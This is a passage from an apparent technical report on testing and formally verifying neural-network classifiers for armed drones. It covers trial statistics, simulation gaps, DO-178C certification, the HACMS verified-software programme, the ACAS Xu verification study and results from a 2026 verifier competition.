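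3,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.5) ≈ 59

independent trials, and the bound would be about 5 per cent.

The rule also assumes that testers draw trials from the same mix of conditions that the system will meet in use. Suppose a system makes 1,000 clean passes, 950 over desert and 50 over snowy forest. Together they give a bound of 0.3 per cent, which is right for a force that will do 95 per cent of its flying over desert. For a force that will fly only over the forest, the 50 forest passes give a bound of 5.8 per cent. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that people speak loosely of a program's reliability when they mean its reliability in a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to convert a figure for one environment into one for another.

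Testers need a right answer to compare against on every trial, and engineers call the source of those answers a test oracle. For images, the oracle is usually an analyst who marks what is in each picture. If the analyst and the classifier both miss a tank under a camouflage net, the testers will record a success.

An Air Force experiment shows how sharply an AI program's accuracy can fall when conditions change. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports a December 2021 account of it by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence official in the service. An experimental target-recognition program did well in ideal conditions, when it had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor with a slanting view. The Air Force then had it look for several missiles in data from a different sensor, which viewed them from almost directly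 overhead. Simpson said the program "was accurate maybe about 25 percent of the time" on the new data.

The 90 per cent in this story was the program's confidence in its answers, three-quarters of which were wrong. People sometimes misreport it as the program's accuracy before conditions changed. The article gives no figure for that accuracy and no number of images, so the case is an anecdote from a credible official rather than a measurement. It still shows why testers shouldn't accept a classifier's scores in place of trials. A network calculates its score from the same image and largely the same parameters as its label, so a change of conditions can easily make both unreliable.

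Simpson blamed the training data. More data would be the obvious remedy, but Defense One notes that Chinese or Russian missiles are much harder to photograph from every angle than pedestrians and streetlights.

### When targets are rare

Most alerts on the border road in the previous section were wrong because there were 200 lorries for every armoured vehicle. A drone that searches a whole province might pass over only one target for every 1,000 objects, and with the same error rates, an even larger share of its alerts would be wrong.

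Take a very good classifier, which detects 99 per cent of targets and raises a false alarm for only 1 per cent of other objects. In 100,000 objects there are 100 targets, and it finds 99 of them. There are also 99,900 other objects, and it raises an alarm for 999 of those. The share of alarms that are right is

99 / (99 + 999) ≈ 9 per cent

An analyst would have to reject ten false alarms for every correct one. This would be tolerable for a search that lists places to check again, but disastrous for a weapon that fires at whatever sets off the alarm.

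Accuracy, the percentage of all answers that are correct, hides the problem. The classifier here is 99 per cent accurate, but a broken one that never raised an alarm would be 99.9 per cent accurate. Testers therefore also need to report precision and recall, as the Department of Defense's manual on operational testing requires, and to state how common targets were in the trial.

Rarity also makes testing more demanding. For half of the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 1,000, which takes 2,995 trials without a false alarm to demonstrate. For nine in ten to be right, the rate would have to fall to about 1 in 9,000, which takes about 27,000 such trials. These trials use ordinary objects, such as lorries that testers can film on any public road, so they are easier to run than trials with enemy vehicles, which are scarce.

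### Designing better trials

The testing described so far, in which people repeat a trial and count the failures, is the least efficient kind. Good testers plan each trial to provide information about several questions at once.

In the Air Force case, the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so nobody could tell from the result alone which change caused the poor performance. A designed experiment would separate their effects. With two sensors, two angles, and either one missile or several, there are eight combinations. If testers run each combination ten times, they can compare 40 trials with the old sensor against 40 with the new one. They can also split the same 80 trials by angle or by number of missiles, again comparing 40 against 40.

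If the testers instead changed one thing at a time from a common starting point, they would need four set-ups of 20 trials each, and every comparison would be between two sets of 20 trials. They would also miss any problem that appears only when two changes are combined, such as the new sensor causing trouble only from overhead.

The number of combinations grows quickly as conditions are added, and ten conditions with two settings each produce 1,024. Combinatorial testing needs fewer trials because it covers every combination of settings within each small group of conditions, rather than across all ten. Six well-chosen trials can include every pair of settings at least once. They will expose a fault that always appears when snow and low sun coincide, but they may miss one that also requires a camouflage net. Six trials are also far too few to estimate a failure rate.

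According to the Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems, Pentagon rules require statistical methods of this kind. The guidebook also recommends sequential testing, in which testers use each round of results to decide what to try next. The operational test office (DOT&E) supports designed experiments too. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes them as a way to get the most information out of scarce resources and to combine data from separate tests.

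The main weakness of designed experiments for testing AI is that their results may not hold between the settings tested. Testers measure performance at a few settings and usually assume that it changes gradually from one to the next. This is reasonable for a wing, whose lift at 11 degrees will be close to its lift at 10 and 12. Littlewood and Strigini warned that nobody can assume such continuity in software, where failures come from particular and non-obvious combinations of events. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a study from the Institute for Defense Analyses, recommends that testers first learn how a system makes its decisions, because they cannot infer how a black box will behave in untested situations. This is good advice when testers can follow it, but suppliers often withhold the details, and a neural network is hard to interpret even for the people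 who trained it.

### Searching for failures in simulation

Simulation gets around the shortage of trials. A computer can generate a snowy border road, place a lorry on it, render what the drone's camera would see and run the real classifier on the picture. It can repeat this thousands of times overnight with different weather, and nobody is in danger if the simulated drone attacks the wrong vehicle.

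Testers can also automate the search for faults. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024) describes DeepTest, a tool that alters the brightness, contrast, scale and rotation of images to find versions that challenge the network. In differential testing, engineers run several similar programs on the same input and treat any disagreement as a sign of a fault. This partly solves the oracle problem, since nobody has to label the input beforehand, but it misses mistakes that all the programs share.

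A search of this kind gives testers a list of faults for engineers to repair and conditions for commanders to avoid, but it doesn't measure a failure rate. If it turns up 500 errors in 10,000 images, the classifier may still be wrong far less than 5 per cent of the time in use, because the search program selects hard cases. If it finds no errors, the testers cannot put n = 10,000 into the formula, because the search did not draw its images in the way that real use would. For an overseer, the list may well be more useful than a more precise average failure rate.

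Testers often mix real and simulated elements, which the Pentagon calls live, virtual and constructive testing. Live testing uses real people and real equipment, virtual testing uses real people and simulated equipment, and constructive testing simulates both. For example, a real analyst might watch a real drone's video of a road, to which a computer has added twenty enemy vehicles that the army does not own. The Department of Defense manual tells testers to combine the three to explore how a system fails without endangering anyone.

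Testers of the F-35 fighter could not recreate dense enemy air defences on an open-air range, so they flew those scenarios in a purpose-built simulator, the Joint Simulation Environment. The director of the operational test office said the simulator had made adequate testing possible. His report, signed in early 2024, informed the decision on full-rate production in a $2 trillion programme (DOT&E). But a simulator has to be updated as the aircraft changes. In its report on fiscal year 2025, DOT&E found that the programme had contracted for only one more delivery of the simulated F-35 after the following year's software release, and called this "unacceptable".

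### Validating the simulation

A simulated trial is evidence about the real drone only to the extent that the simulation behaves like the real world. The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook calls the difference between the two the "reality gap". For example, simulated snow may lack the glare that confuses the drone's camera, and simulated drivers may never make the mistakes that real drivers make.

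Suppose the classifier gets through 300,000 simulated passes without an error, which puts its failure rate in the simulator below 1 in 100,000. To check the simulator, testers recreate 30 of these passes with a real drone, and the outcomes match every time. By the same formula, 30 matches leave room for a mismatch in as many as 9.5 per cent of cases. The real failure rate can be as high as the simulated failure rate plus the rate of mismatches:

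0.001 per cent + 9.5 per cent ≈ 9.5 per cent

By this calculation, the 300,000 simulated passes have added almost nothing to the 30 real ones, and another million simulated passes would not help. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar point in 2011. They wrote that faster computers had made very long tests practical, but that the doubt was now whether the testing software and the oracle could be trusted.

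The calculation is a worst case because it assumes that nothing else is known about the simulator. Engineers may understand the camera's optics well and may have checked that part of the simulation separately. They can also learn more from each flight by comparing the classifier's exact scores in the two settings, not just whether it was right. The Department of Defense guidebook treats simulation as a complement to live tests, never a replacement. It recommends comparing the spread of results as well as the average, and using government-owned simulators so that the developer does not assess its own work.

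Some systems are too dangerous to test live and too hard to simulate credibly. The hunting drone, which chooses its own targets, may be one of them. Porter and colleagues suggest handling such systems as hospitals handle junior doctors. The force would at first field only the least risky function, under supervision, while the system records what it would have done with more freedom to act. The drone would fly unarmed, send alerts to an analyst, and log each vehicle it would have attacked.

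This method produces many trials in real conditions. Ten drones that each pass 300 lorries a day would collect 3,000 trials daily, enough in principle to support a bound of 1 in 1,000. In practice, the drones would see many of the same lorries repeatedly, and somebody would have to check the logs. The trials would also come from a peacetime border, where nobody is yet trying to fool the drones.

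## Why does ordinary software verification not carry over to learned components?

Testers can only sample a system's behavior, so engineers who write safety-critical software don't rely on trials alone. They also check that every part of a program has a stated purpose, and sometimes they prove mathematically that the program can never misbehave in a particular way. These methods suit much of the armed drone's software, including its autopilot, its radio link and the rule for releasing the missile, but they mostly fail for its classifier.

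### From requirement to code to test

Civil aviation's main standard for airborne software, DO-178C, lists objectives that a developer must meet, with the most for Level A software, whose failure could be catastrophic, and the fewest for Level E, whose failure has no effect on safety. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) describes a process in which developers write high-level requirements, refine them into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from, and then write the code. Developers must keep links between the requirements, code and tests so that an auditor can trace any requirement to the code that implements it, and any piece of code back to the reason it exists.

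Suppose the drone may release its missile only if the analyst has confirmed the target, the drone is inside the approved area, and the safety switch is off. By mistake, the programmer writes a rule that requires the analyst's confirmation but only one of the other two conditions.

| Test | Analyst confirmed | Inside the area | Safety off | Correct answer | Faulty program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
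| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Release | Release |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | Hold | Hold |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Hold | Release |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | Hold | Release |

Tests 1 and 2 run every line of the rule and take the decision both ways, but they miss the mistake, which tests 3 and 4 each expose. To ensure that developers run tests like 3 and 4, the standard uses modified condition/decision coverage, a measure that requires tests in which each condition changes the outcome by itself. Level A requires this for all the code. Level B requires only that tests run every line and take every decision both ways, and Level C only that they run every line, according to Jama Software's *What Is DO-178C?* Levels D and E have no such requirement.

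Measuring coverage also helps engineers find code that should not be there. If tests based on the requirements never run some part of the program, a test or a requirement is missing, or the part is something nobody asked for, such as a leftover routine that releases the missile during ground checks.

### Model checking and theorem proving

Full test coverage still leaves most sequences of events untried. Formal verification can check all of them at once by proving mathematically that a system, or a model of it, has a stated property for every input in a stated set.

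In model checking, engineers describe the system as a finite set of states and the possible moves between them. A program then explores every state the system can reach. If a state violates the property being checked, the program reports the sequence of steps that leads there. For the drone, the property might be that it never fires on an out-of-date confirmation. The checker might find that when the radio link drops and returns after the analyst confirms a target, the drone still treats the old confirmation as valid. A test team could easily miss that sequence of events.

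In theorem proving, people write a proof and a computer checks each step. The proof can cover an unlimited number of cases and apply to the actual code, but it takes a lot of work. A well-known example is seL4, a microkernel (the core of an operating system, which controls what every other program may access). Its developers proved that the code never does anything its specification does not allow. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports about 10,000 lines of code and 480,000 lines of proof. Design and programming took two person-years, and the proof took eleven more.

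The same article gives good evidence that such proofs are useful. Researchers tested several compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine code, on randomly generated programs and found 325 bugs. One of the compilers, CompCert, came with a proof of correctness. Its bugs were in a part that the proof did not cover and in its assumptions about the hardware. In six years of processor time, the tests found no errors in the part that its developers had proved correct.

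### The DARPA programme

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, tried these methods in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which aimed to build drones that attackers could not take over. Researchers worked first on a hobbyist's quadcopter and then on the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot.

The programme began with a "red team" of professional hackers attacking the original versions of the two aircraft. They took control of the quadcopter in flight and needed less than an hour for the helicopter, according to Cofer, Gacek and colleagues in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*.

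The researchers then rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code, by the count in DARPA's *HACMS*. Fisher and colleagues list three properties that they proved:

- the software never reads or writes memory it should not touch, which rules out a large family of attacks;
- the quadcopter discards every message that is malformed or does not come from an authorised sender;
- every proper message that reaches the quadcopter eventually gets a response from the motor controller.

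The red team had six weeks, all the source code and all the design documents, and could not break in remotely.

In the next round, the researchers gave the red team full administrator rights inside the compartment that held the camera software. They had not verified this software, so they used seL4 to isolate it from the rest of the system. The red team wrecked the camera software while the quadcopter was flying, but could not get out of the compartment or affect the flight.

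In February 2017 the helicopter flew near Mesa, Arizona, with a safety pilot aboard, while rogue camera software and a virus on a USB stick attacked its mission computer. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports that the attack compromised some subsystems but did not affect safe flight. In its final report, the red team said it found no memory corruption and no breach of the compartments in any of the formally verified parts it assessed.

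These accounts come from people who ran the programme or worked on it, but giving attackers the source code and an administrator's password is a demanding test. The researchers acknowledge limits to the results. They assumed that the hardware works and that authorised users may give any order, including one to crash, and they could not prevent jamming. The helicopter's flight computer ran a commercial operating system that had not been formally verified. No single theorem covered the security of the whole aircraft, which the researchers inferred informally from proofs about its parts.

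The quadcopter's camera software looked for objects of a given colour and drew boxes around them, as Cofer and colleagues explain. Of the software on board, it came closest to target recognition, and the researchers classed it as untrusted. They proved that it could not interfere with the flight software, but not that its boxes were in the right place. That was enough for their purpose, because a misplaced box could not crash the aircraft. On the armed drone, however, the classifier could label a lorry as an armoured vehicle, and the message would still be well formed and come from an authorised component. Every theorem could therefore hold while the analyst receives a false alert.

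### No specification for a tank

Every method so far compares a program with a statement of what it should do. Fisher and colleagues point out that some of these statements are harder to write than others. One sentence is enough for a compiler, which is correct if the machine code does what the source code means. A correct specification of a microkernel is long, but specialists can write that too.

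Nobody has managed to write a specification that defines, in terms of pixels, which pictures show an armoured vehicle. A rule for tanks such as "it has tracks and a turret" would need a further rule for which pixels make a track, and snow may hide the tracks while a net hides the turret. If engineers had a rule that worked, they could program it instead of training a network. The number of possible pictures is not the main obstacle. Even for a grey image of only 100 by 100 pixels, that number has more than 24,000 digits, but proofs often cover sets that large.

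An analyst's judgement can replace the rule, but only for pictures that an analyst has looked at. The contract in the first section relied on such judgements when it required the classifier to find 90 per cent of the vehicles in an agreed set of images. Testers can check this precise specification, but it constrains only the total on those images and does not cover the next picture from the drone. Mathematicians can still prove narrower properties of a network, such as that slightly brightening a given picture never changes its label, because these properties do not depend on what a tank is.

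Requirements are also hard to write for systems that don't process images. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems gives the example of a robot arm that must avoid objects while picking up a tool. The requirement "The arm shall not contact objects" would forbid the arm from grasping the tool, while a list of forbidden objects would omit any the engineers did not anticipate. The guidebook warns that engineers tend to write requirements that are either so detailed that they leave the designer no choices or too vague to test. Requirements for language models are even harder to write because the models produce open-ended text and there may be many acceptable answers.

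### Parameters that nobody can trace

Suppose developers accept a loose requirement, such as "do not report lorries as armoured vehicles", and try to trace it into the classifier. In an ordinary program, a reviewer could point to the lines that deal with lorries, but in a neural network nearly all of the parameters contribute to every answer, and no separate group of them handles lorries. Dmitriev and colleagues consider it practically impossible to map the parameters to particular functions, so the standard's traceability objectives cannot be met in practice.

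This also removes a way of catching unwanted behaviour. The Pentagon guidebook gives the example of a vehicle whose vision component has learned to stop at a certain shade of red, regardless of the object's shape. In hand-written code, that would be a rule that matched no requirement, and a reviewer would ask why it was there. In a network, the behaviour is spread across parameters that also contribute to wanted behaviour, so there is no separate rule for a reviewer to question.

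Measuring coverage is easy for a network, but the result means very little. A typical neuron multiplies its inputs by its parameters, adds them up and passes on the total if it is above zero:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The program repeats this calculation for every neuron and every picture, with hardly any branches. Dmitriev and colleagues cite a case in which a single randomly chosen input ran all of a network's code. Full coverage of the missile-release rule took some thought and exposed a mistake, but a photograph of an empty field would be enough to cover the classifier's code.

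Testers could count neurons instead of lines of code, adding test pictures until every neuron has given an output above zero at least once. But the label depends on which neurons are active together and how strongly. A network with 1,000 neurons has up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive neurons, a number with 302 digits. A few hundred desert pictures might activate every neuron without producing any of the combinations that snow pictures produce.

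Dmitriev and colleagues found a way for a network to comply with DO-178C without changing the standard. They treat the trained network as a set of low-level requirements, since it consists of simple arithmetic that a programmer can turn into code. The code then traces to the network, although the network doesn't trace to any higher-level requirements. This is acceptable at Level D because the standard sets no objectives for low-level requirements there. The approach is reasonable for software whose failure would have only minor effects. But it works because Level D omits the objectives that are hard for a network to meet, so compliance gives no reason to think that the network makes fewer errors.

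### Retraining changes everything at once

When programmers edit a missile-release rule, the links between requirements, code and tests show what else they need to check. Proofs can be divided up in a similar way. The verified C compiler CompCert works in more than ten passes, each with its own proof, so a change to one pass leaves most of the other proofs intact.

A network has no such divisions, because each step of training nudges nearly all of its parameters at once. If the developer adds 5,000 snowy pictures and retrains the classifier, it may improve in snow but get worse at recognising lorries in the desert, and nobody can tell this from the changed parameters. The National Academies committee therefore treated a retrained network as a new version that testers must evaluate again.

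A component that keeps learning in service becomes a new version without anyone deciding to change it. In another of the guidebook's examples, a vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces, a change so slight that its operators may not notice. The guidebook describes test results for such systems as a snapshot.

### What the Pentagon tells its testers

The guidebook, which the Pentagon issued in September 2025, recommends formal verification and suggests only the HACMS programme's website for further reading. The guidebook lists four challenges that the method helps with: requirements, exploitable vulnerabilities, safety, and the adequacy and coverage of tests. The list omits what the guidebook calls black-box components (learned software whose reasoning testers cannot see) and dynamic learning (learning in service).

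A table elsewhere in the guidebook sets 29 methods against 15 challenges and marks the same four challenges for formal verification. The chapters on black-box components and dynamic learning each list useful methods, mostly testing and monitoring, and neither list includes formal verification.

However, the guidebook also describes a start-to-finish testing process, which the table lists as helping with all 15 challenges. That process includes mathematical analysis of "formal models of AI algorithms" to establish performance guarantees, so the Pentagon has not ruled out proofs about AI. The omissions are fairly good evidence of what it currently advises test teams to do about learned components, but weak evidence of what mathematicians might achieve.

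The guidebook overstates what formal verification can do when it says that the method ensures that requirements are complete. Proof tools can show that two requirements contradict each other, as with the robot arm, but they cannot show that the requirements omit a condition nobody thought of, such as snow. The guidebook acknowledges elsewhere that people write an autonomous system's requirements without knowing what situations it will meet.

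### Requirements on the data and the aircraft

Aviation engineers have a constructive reply. Developers who cannot specify the inside of a network can still specify the data that shape it, the conditions in which people may use it and the system around it. For the armed drone, the requirements might read as follows:

- Operating conditions: daylight, a height of 300 to 1,000 metres, and no more than 30 centimetres of snow.
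- Data: at least 500 armoured vehicles and 5,000 lorries for each combination of terrain and snow depth, with two analysts agreeing on every label.
- Performance: a false alert for no more than 1 lorry in 1,000, in each of those combinations.
- Whole system: no missile release unless the analyst has confirmed the target from a picture less than two seconds old.

Auditors can check the data, testers can measure the error rate, and programmers can verify the release rule by the methods that worked for HACMS. An official would learn far more from these checks than from a claim that the classifier is "accurate".

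SAE International, an engineering standards body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to write a standard along these lines, numbered ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides the committee presented to American regulators, explains that developers draw a boundary around the network and its data processing and treat everything inside as one unit. Requirements for the whole system then govern that unit's performance, data quality and development process. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), a regulator, takes a similar approach in non-binding guidance from 2024, asking applicants to define the operating conditions and show that their data cover them.

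The standard is late. The first ballot at SAE ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee hoped at the time to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's web page, lists the document as a draft with a target publication date of December 31, 2026. Supporting material, worked examples and a study of reinforcement learning are due in mid-2027.

Even the finished standard will not supply what the classifier lacks. Performance requirements still have to be checked by counting errors in trials, which are limited by sample size and changing conditions. Data requirements can cover only the conditions that somebody has listed. The Pentagon guidebook estimates that weather, terrain, traffic and enemy actions could easily combine in billions or trillions of ways. No developer will collect data on 500 tanks for each combination, so developers would have to group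 the conditions, and they could group them badly.

The draft is also deliberately narrow. It covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use, and it leaves out information security, which the committee is studying separately. That gap may be tolerable in a first edition for airliners, but a military classifier will face people trying to deceive it. The draft also stops at Level C, one level above what Dmitriev and colleagues achieved under the old rules, and developers may not use it where a failure could have worse effects than that level covers. If a military authority graded the death of a lorry driver on the same scale, the hunting drone's classifier would almost certainly exceed that limit.

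## What can be proved about a neural network?

Nobody can define a tank in terms of pixels, but a trained network is a fixed calculation, and mathematicians can prove narrower statements about it. Each statement needs a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs. If f is the network, the thing to prove is that

for every x in X, f(x) lies in Y

For the drone's classifier, X might contain every picture that differs from one photograph of a lorry by at most 2 brightness levels out of 255 at each pixel. Y might contain every output that gives "lorry" the highest score. If the network maps every picture in X to an output in Y, it is locally robust around that photograph. Even for a greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels, X contains far too many pictures to test one by one.

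According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), local robustness is the most widely studied property. Programs that look for such proofs, called verifiers, usually search for a counterexample, which is an input in X whose output lies outside Y. Showing that no counterexample exists proves the property.

A verifier checks whether a network has a given property and answers "true", "false" or "unknown". *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the usual definitions of soundness and completeness. A verifier is sound if the property really holds whenever it answers "true", and complete if it answers "true" whenever the property holds. Neither is enough alone, since a program that always answered "unknown" would be sound but useless, and one that always answered "true" would be complete but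 dangerous. An approving official should care more about soundness, because an unsound verifier can certify a faulty network, while an incomplete one can only fail to certify a good one.

### A proof by hand

Take a tiny network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. It has two neurons and one output:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose engineers want to prove that y is never more than 1.5. The easiest method is to track the smallest and largest values that each quantity can take. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1, and h₂ has the same range. Adding the two ranges puts y between 0 and 2, which is correct but too loose to prove the claim.

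The bound is loose because the method allows h₁ and h₂ to both be large, which can't happen. Splitting the problem into two cases solves this. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, then h₂ is 0 and y equals x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₂ is larger, then h₁ is 0 and y equals x₂ − x₁, which is again at most 1. One of the cases must apply, so y never exceeds 1, which proves the claim for infinitely many inputs.

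Each neuron of this kind is either off, with an output of zero, or on. Splitting on one neuron gives two cases, and splitting on n neurons can give 2ⁿ.

There is probably no general way around this. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued that finding out whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it. But a method that always settled the question quickly would also solve a huge family of scheduling problems and logic puzzles for which no fast general method is known. Their argument works by building logic puzzles out of neurons. For example, if q₁, q₂ and q₃ are each 0 or 1, then

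1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise, so it computes "q₁ or q₂ or q₃". With enough pieces like this, engineers could turn any such puzzle into a network that has a counterexample exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found gaps in this proof and repaired them. They also showed that the problem stays NP-complete for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. These results describe the worst case, but many actual networks are much easier to verify.

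### Four ways to get a guarantee

Reluplex, a verifier built by Katz and colleagues, uses constraint solving. It treats every neuron as a rule that links two numbers, starts with values that may break some of the rules, and corrects the violations one at a time. It splits a neuron into its on and off cases only after five repairs to that neuron have failed. Katz and colleagues often found that after they had split about a tenth of the neurons, each remaining neuron had only one possible state, on or off. This kind of method always finishes on very small networks. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025), a study for a space application, used networks of this kind, with one layer of 10 neurons.

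Bound propagation is faster. It resembles the range-tracking in the example above, but the better versions use sloping lines instead of fixed limits. When z lies between −1 and 1, max(0, z) is never above the line (z + 1)/2. For the tiny network, this gives

h₁ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2

h₂ ≤ (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2

When the engineers add the two lines, the inputs cancel out, which proves that y is at most 1 without splitting the problem. On larger networks the lines give somewhat loose bounds, so the verifier splits the problem where the bounds are loosest and calculates new ones for each part. Graphics processors can handle thousands of these parts at once.

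Random smoothing replaces certainty with statistics. The drone's computer would make many copies of each picture, add random noise to every copy, classify them all and take the majority label. A slight change to the picture hardly alters the mix of noisy copies, so a label that wins by a wide margin will still win. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the label wins on a share p of all possible noisy copies, the majority label stays the same within a distance

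R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, σ is 0.1, and all of 1,000 noisy copies come out as "lorry". By the 3/n rule, p is at least 0.997 with 95 per cent confidence, so R is about 0.27. That covers a change of 70 brightness levels out of 255 in a single pixel, but less than one level if every pixel in a picture of 100 by 100 changes. The guarantee also belongs to the majority vote and not to the original classifier, so the drone would have to classify many copies of every frame in the 200 milliseconds it has.

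A network that steers a vehicle needs another kind of analysis, because each of its outputs changes its next input. In reachability analysis, engineers start with a set of possible positions and speeds, calculate every command the network could give, and use the laws of motion to work out the vehicle's possible positions and speeds a moment later. They repeat this calculation and check at each step whether the set includes a collision. Any overestimate carries over into the next step, so the set can grow until it is too large to prove anything.

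### The ACAS Xu study

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid other aircraft. It can advise a weak or strong turn to either side, or "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed. Its developers had stored this advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, a lot for a certified aircraft computer. As a prototype, they replaced the table with 45 networks that needed less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network had 300 neurons and five inputs, which were physical quantities such as the other aircraft's distance and speed.

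Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these could not rule out bad advice in situations that were not simulated. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. A lower score means better advice.

| Property | Networks checked | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, out of time on 4 |
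| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 for each | Proved for all |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Out of time |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the network repeats it or gives "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample |
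| Four others, such as turning strongly right when an aircraft approaches closely from the left | 1 for each | Proved |

The 41 proofs in the first row took more than two and a half hours each on average. The single counterexample near the bottom revealed a disagreement with the original table, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining the network. The 35 counterexamples in the second row were harmless. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, even when the other aircraft is far away, which Katz and colleagues explain was acceptable. The fault was in the requirement, and attempting the proof was useful because it revealed this.

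Each of the ten properties is about a single piece of advice. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, investigated whether an aircraft that follows the advice second by second will avoid a collision. They made the problem easy for the networks by assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeys at once, and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed. They then worked backwards from every possible near collision, with the aircraft at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart horizontally, to find situations that could lead to it.

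To make this feasible, they rounded the positions, speeds and headings before feeding them to the networks. When they could not prove the rounded system safe, they made the rounding finer until they found collisions in the original system too. With tighter limits on the aircraft's own speed, they could prove the rounded system safe.

The networks were an early prototype, so the finding does not imply that any aircraft in service is unsafe. But it is strong evidence that an official should not accept a list of proved properties as proof that a system is safe. The developers wanted to prevent collisions, but the absence of collisions was not one of the ten properties.

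### The 2026 verification competition

Researchers have held a yearly competition between verifiers since 2020. In the latest one, 13 verifiers attempted up to 3,373 problems in the main track, and the networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses bound propagation with splitting. It solved 3,164 problems, or 94 per cent, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Three verifiers solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, including those on which Reluplex had run out of time. Vibecheck came second overall. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

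Progress over the nine years has been very fast, but the army should not expect a 94 per cent chance of success with its own classifier, because the contestants proposed many of the problems themselves and 1,080 of the 3,373 involve sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters. The table gives a selection.

| Problem set | Parameters | What varies in the input | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
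| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Distance, angles and speeds | 186 of 186 |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | From one pixel to all 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| Indoor object recognition | 466,000 to 7.4 million | Tiny camera movements, such as a hundredth of a millimetre | 99 of 100 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Every pixel, by 1 level out of 255 | 123 of 200 |

The winner did worst on the vision transformers, though they are far smaller than the image classifiers above them. The difficulty of a proof depends on the calculations inside the network and the size of X, as well as the number of parameters. A buyer therefore learns very little from a supplier's proof about a network with 138 million parameters without knowing which inputs it covers. The camera movements in the third row are far too small to matter for a drone, whose camera moves several metres between frames.

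Developers can train a network to make proofs about it easier, but they tend to lose accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report results for state-of-the-art networks trained this way, using a standard set of small photographs with ten labels. One network labels 83.5 per cent of the test pictures correctly, and for 66.0 per cent the verifier can also prove that no change of up to 2 levels per pixel would alter the label. When the developers trained a network of the same design to withstand changes of up to 8 levels, the figures fell to 57.2 and 35.5 per cent. Few commanders would want a classifier that mislabels more than four pictures in ten, even if some of its results could be proved.

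### Mistakes by the verifiers

Eight of the 13 verifiers, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues count the two faults together, so the number of false proofs is unknown. A new program had the most faulty answers, 955, which its developer blames on a last-minute bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. The winner had one, on a set of problems in which its own developers had hidden counterexamples to catch unsound verifiers.

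False proofs are hard to detect. When two verifiers disagree, the one that returns "false" has to produce a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network. If every verifier wrongly returns "true", the error goes unnoticed. One entrant, ACT, returned "true" for all 200 vision transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. This may be a real advance, but the problems' designers had removed most of those with counterexamples, and warn that the set may not expose unsound verifiers.

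The organisers hope eventually to require verifiers to output a proof that a separate program can check. A military buyer could ask for the same. Until such proofs are common, it would be sensible to run at least two verifiers written by different teams and to check that each can find planted counterexamples.

### What a robustness proof leaves out

A proof that the drone's classifier is locally robust around a photograph shows that it gives every similar picture the same label, but not that the label is correct. If the classifier labelled a photograph of a snow-covered lorry "armoured vehicle", the proof would show that it makes the same mistake on every similar picture. A classifier that labelled every picture "nothing of interest" would be perfectly robust.

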